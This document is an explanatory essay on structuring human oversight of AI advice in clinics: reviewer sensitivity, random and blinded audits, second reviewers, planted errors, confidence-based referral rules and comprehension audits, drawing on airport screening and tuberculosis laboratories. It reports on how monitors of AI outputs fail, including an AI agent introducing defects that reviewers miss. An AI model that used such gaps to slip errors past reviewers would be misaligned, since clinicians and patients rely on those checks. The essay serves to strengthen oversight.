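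With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, this worker would spend about 9 minutes on each output and miss 8.5 errors. With 5 errors, the worker would stop checking and miss all 5. Making the AI ten times as accurate would therefore reduce missed errors by only about 40%, instead of the 90% in the table. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and a missed diagnosis can be far worse than losing ten hours, which would justify checking even a very accurate AI.

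Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts containing nine figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react differently, but a clinic should be careful about telling reviewers how accurate an AI is if nobody has measured this on the clinic's own patients.

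Reviewers may not notice that they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without causing a visible failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

A better display may not solve this either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested one that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

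Airports try to keep security staff attentive by limiting how long they inspect X-ray images at a time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limit is 20 minutes, although there is little evidence on how performance changes over a shift.

### A simulation of nurses who rely on AI

The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's sensitivity. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulated nurses who follow most of an AI's advice, using the formula

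share of decisions that are wrong = share of advice followed × (1 − AI accuracy).

For a new nurse doing complex tasks, the simulation gives an error rate of 41% when the AI is right half the time, 26% when it is right 70% of the time and 9% when it is right 90% of the time. At 95% accuracy, as in the example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the nurse would follow 96% of the advice by the same formula, so about 48 of the 50 errors would get through instead of 10.

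No nurses took part, though. Tajima based the effect of AI accuracy on experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online used a computer model to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. The effects of experience and task complexity are assumptions.

The formula also assumes that nurses are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. A nurse with some relevant knowledge should do better. But the formula also understates errors, because it counts every decision to reject the AI's advice as correct. Tajima also analysed a version without that assumption. If the new nurse is right 70% of the time alone, the error rate with the 90% accurate AI rises from 9% to about 11%.

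### Auditing accepted outputs

The doctor never sees the 827 outputs that the reviewer accepted, so the clinic doesn't know about the 10 errors among them. An audit can reveal some of these. If an expert checks 100 of the 827 at random, the chance of missing all 10 errors is

(727 ÷ 827) × (726 ÷ 826) × … × (718 ÷ 818) = 27%.

The audit therefore finds at least one error about 73% of the time, but it finds only 1.2 of the 10 on average, so it won't correct many. It is more useful for detecting when the reviewer has stopped checking properly. If the reviewer had accepted all 1,000 outputs, including the 50 errors, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time.

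An audit of 100 outputs is too small to measure the reviewer's sensitivity precisely. The clinic knows from the referrals that the reviewer caught 40 errors, and each error found in the audit represents about 8 among all the accepted outputs. The estimated sensitivity would therefore be 100% if the audit found no errors, 83% if it found one, and 71% if it found two. The clinic would need to combine several months of audits before judging the reviewer.

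Showing that errors are rare also takes a large sample. If 300 audited outputs contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of clean cases, as before). In Lijo's example, a worker would need 352 clean audits before it was safe to stop checking.

### Blinded rechecking in laboratories

Tuberculosis laboratories have long used audits like this. A technician looks for bacteria in a sputum sample under a microscope, and someone else later rechecks some of the slides. In its guidance, the Stop TB Partnership considers rechecking a random sample of routine slides the most efficient method, because it monitors everyday work.

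The person rechecking should not know the first result. WHO's *External Quality Assessment* describes two Mexican states where laboratories appeared to detect 99.7% and 98.9% of positive slides when checkers knew the original results, but 86.7% and 84.7% when checkers re-examined random slides without knowing them. The checks were four years apart, and the earlier slides were not a random sample, so blinding may not explain the whole difference.

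An auditor of AI advice should similarly form an opinion from the patient's record before seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. This takes longer than reading the answer and agreeing with it.

*Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* (Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues, 2023) covers ten years of blinded rechecking in Uganda. Every quarter, a district supervisor picked ten slides from each laboratory and a first controller re-examined them. A second controller settled any disagreement between the first controller and the laboratory. Among the 660 laboratories that took part throughout, false negatives fell from 2.9% to 0.7% and false positives from 12.8% to 8.6%.

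Rechecking may have helped, but the study had no control group, and Uganda also improved training, microscopes and recruitment. The programme planned to check 40 slides per laboratory each year, but the totals for 2017 work out at about 23.

Other countries have adapted the method. In Tajikistan, coordinators calculate a sample size for each laboratory and accept no errors in the sample, according to *External Quality Assessment of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Tuberculosis Laboratories*. *District level external quality assurance (EQA) of malaria microscopy in Pakistan* describes a pilot for malaria slides that used the same sample size everywhere to keep the work simple.

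### Why a second reviewer may add little

The clinic could replace the audit with a second lay reviewer who reads the 827 accepted outputs. Suppose this reviewer has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and raises false alarms independently.

| Overlap in what the reviewers miss | Errors still accepted | All referrals |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 2 | 295 |
| Neither can detect 5 of the first reviewer's 10 misses | about 6 | 292 |
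| Both miss the same 10 errors | 10 | 287 |

In the last row, the second reviewer sends the doctor 114 more sound outputs and catches no additional errors. In the middle row, even ten more reviewers with the same training could not bring the number of errors below 5. People who learned from the same short course are likely to share blind spots, which is also a risk when peers rate one another's work.

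The Ugandan programme had this weakness too. The second controller saw only the slides on which the laboratory and the first controller disagreed, so if both had missed the bacteria, nobody looked again.

Someone with different knowledge would help more. A pharmacist might catch a dangerous combination of drugs that two community health workers had missed. A second AI system might also help, either by checking the answer directly or by acting as a critic or debater. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers containing 100 planted errors and found that LLMs differed surprisingly in which errors they caught, so using several together helped. The test did not count false alarms.

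Adding an AI checker can weaken human checking over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much practice to give its staff. With a very good automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with a weaker one, but it stops giving staff routine practice. When the very good checker first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% when the weaker one first fails. These figures illustrate the argument and don't come from a real organisation.

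### Planted errors

A clinic can measure how well a reviewer catches errors much faster by planting errors than by waiting for real ones. Airports do this by adding images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener flags a bag, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed data on 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. It took an average of 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum recommended if a low score has consequences for the screener.

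Screeners who found more planted threats also did better when testers tried to smuggle real weapons and dummy bombs through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79% of the testers' items, a lower share than for planted threats, so their scores overstated how well they would detect real threats. The airport's system didn't measure false alarms, but a clinic should, since a reviewer who flags everything would catch every planted error.

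Planting 30 errors among 1,000 outputs that already contain 5 would raise the error rate from one in 200 to about one in 29, which should help keep the reviewer alert. But a reviewer who reads ten outputs a day would need about 16 months to see 100 planted errors at that rate, so a small clinic would get a useful score sooner from a separate test.

Planted errors have to be hard enough to find. The first set in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* was so easy that the AI models found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. A clinic could do the same by removing a symptom from a practice case and seeing whether the reviewer asks about it. This method tests only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so a reviewer who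 catches every wrong dose may still miss wrong diagnoses.

### Fixed rules and remote experts

A fixed rule can refer cases without relying on the reviewer's judgement. A clinic might refer every infant with a danger sign, or every output in which the AI's stated confidence is below a set level.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested confidence rules on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury soon after a scan. They used half the questions to choose a confidence threshold for each system that should make the AI and human reviewers together at least 76% accurate, then tested the thresholds on the other half.

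Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 (72.8% accurate) had to refer 39.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 (72.5%) had to refer 29.6%, because its confidence better indicated whether it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence levels, and no threshold met the researchers' target without referring every case. A clinic choosing an AI should consider both how often it is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

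No people reviewed the referred cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still meet the target, which was 68% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4.

In the example with 50 errors, suppose a rule sends the doctor the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence, and these contain 20 of the errors. If the lay reviewer checks the other 900 as accurately as before, 6 errors get through instead of 10, and the doctor sees 246 cases instead of 173. The reviewer may do worse, because the AI was confident about the remaining errors.

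The expert can advise remotely. In the South African HIV trial, clinicians were on call for both groups, so the trial can't show how much their advice helped. A remote doctor depends on what the worker reports, and should ask for new observations rather than only read the AI's reply.

### Auditing whether people understand

An audit of outputs can't show whether the reviewer thought about them, because someone who accepts a correct answer without reading it gets the same result as someone who checked it carefully.

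In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose directly testing people's understanding of the work at companies that use AI to write the code and run the experiments behind new AI models. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. They would pass, pass with conditions or fail. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it.

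The number of random audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues also studied code reviews in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention, but they may have moved some of their checking elsewhere, and a count of comments doesn't measure how well they understand the code.

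Nobody has piloted the audits. A clinic would need to change them before using them, because a community health worker who couldn't explain a doctor-level diagnosis would fail the audit. The clinic could instead ask which checks the worker made and why they didn't refer the patient. These questions would identify workers who approve everything automatically, but not wrong diagnoses that a careful worker couldn't detect.

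### Comparing the options

| Structure | Errors it can catch | Expertise and cost | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay review with referral | Those the reviewer can recognise | Little training, but many referrals to a doctor | Reviewer misses errors or refers too much | Tested on AI advice, with mixed results |
| Second lay reviewer | Those the first missed and the second can recognise | Doubles the reading and adds referrals | Both have the same blind spots | Tested with AI reviewers, and with groups of people judging AI debates |
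| Fixed referral rule | Those in cases covered by the rule | Experts set the rule and handle the referrals | AI is confident but wrong, or the rule omits a danger | Tested on AI answers, with human review assumed |
| Remote expert advice | Those that the reported facts reveal | An expert on call | Worker doesn't call or leaves out a fact | Used in health programmes, but its separate effect is unclear |
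| Blinded expert audit | A sample of those the reviewer accepted | Expert time for each sampled case | Sample is too small, or the expert is wrong | Used routinely in laboratories; AI researchers use blinded review in trials |
| Planted errors | None directly; they measure the reviewer | Experts prepare realistic cases | Planted errors are too easy or the wrong kind | Used routinely in airports; tested on AI reviewers and in experiments with doctors |
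| Comprehension audit | Approval without understanding | Specialist auditors and long meetings | People prepare answers, or standards are too low | Proposed for AI companies but not piloted |

Expert time limits how many of these methods a clinic can combine. In the example with 50 errors, the doctor has to make 273 decisions for every 1,000 outputs, 173 on referrals and 100 in an audit of accepted outputs. If the doctor has time for only 200, it would be better to keep a smaller audit and use its results, together with the false alarms among the referrals, to teach the reviewer which cases don't need a doctor. The clinic may be tempted to drop the audit instead, because only the referred patients are waiting, but it would then no longer learn which errors the reviewer accepts.
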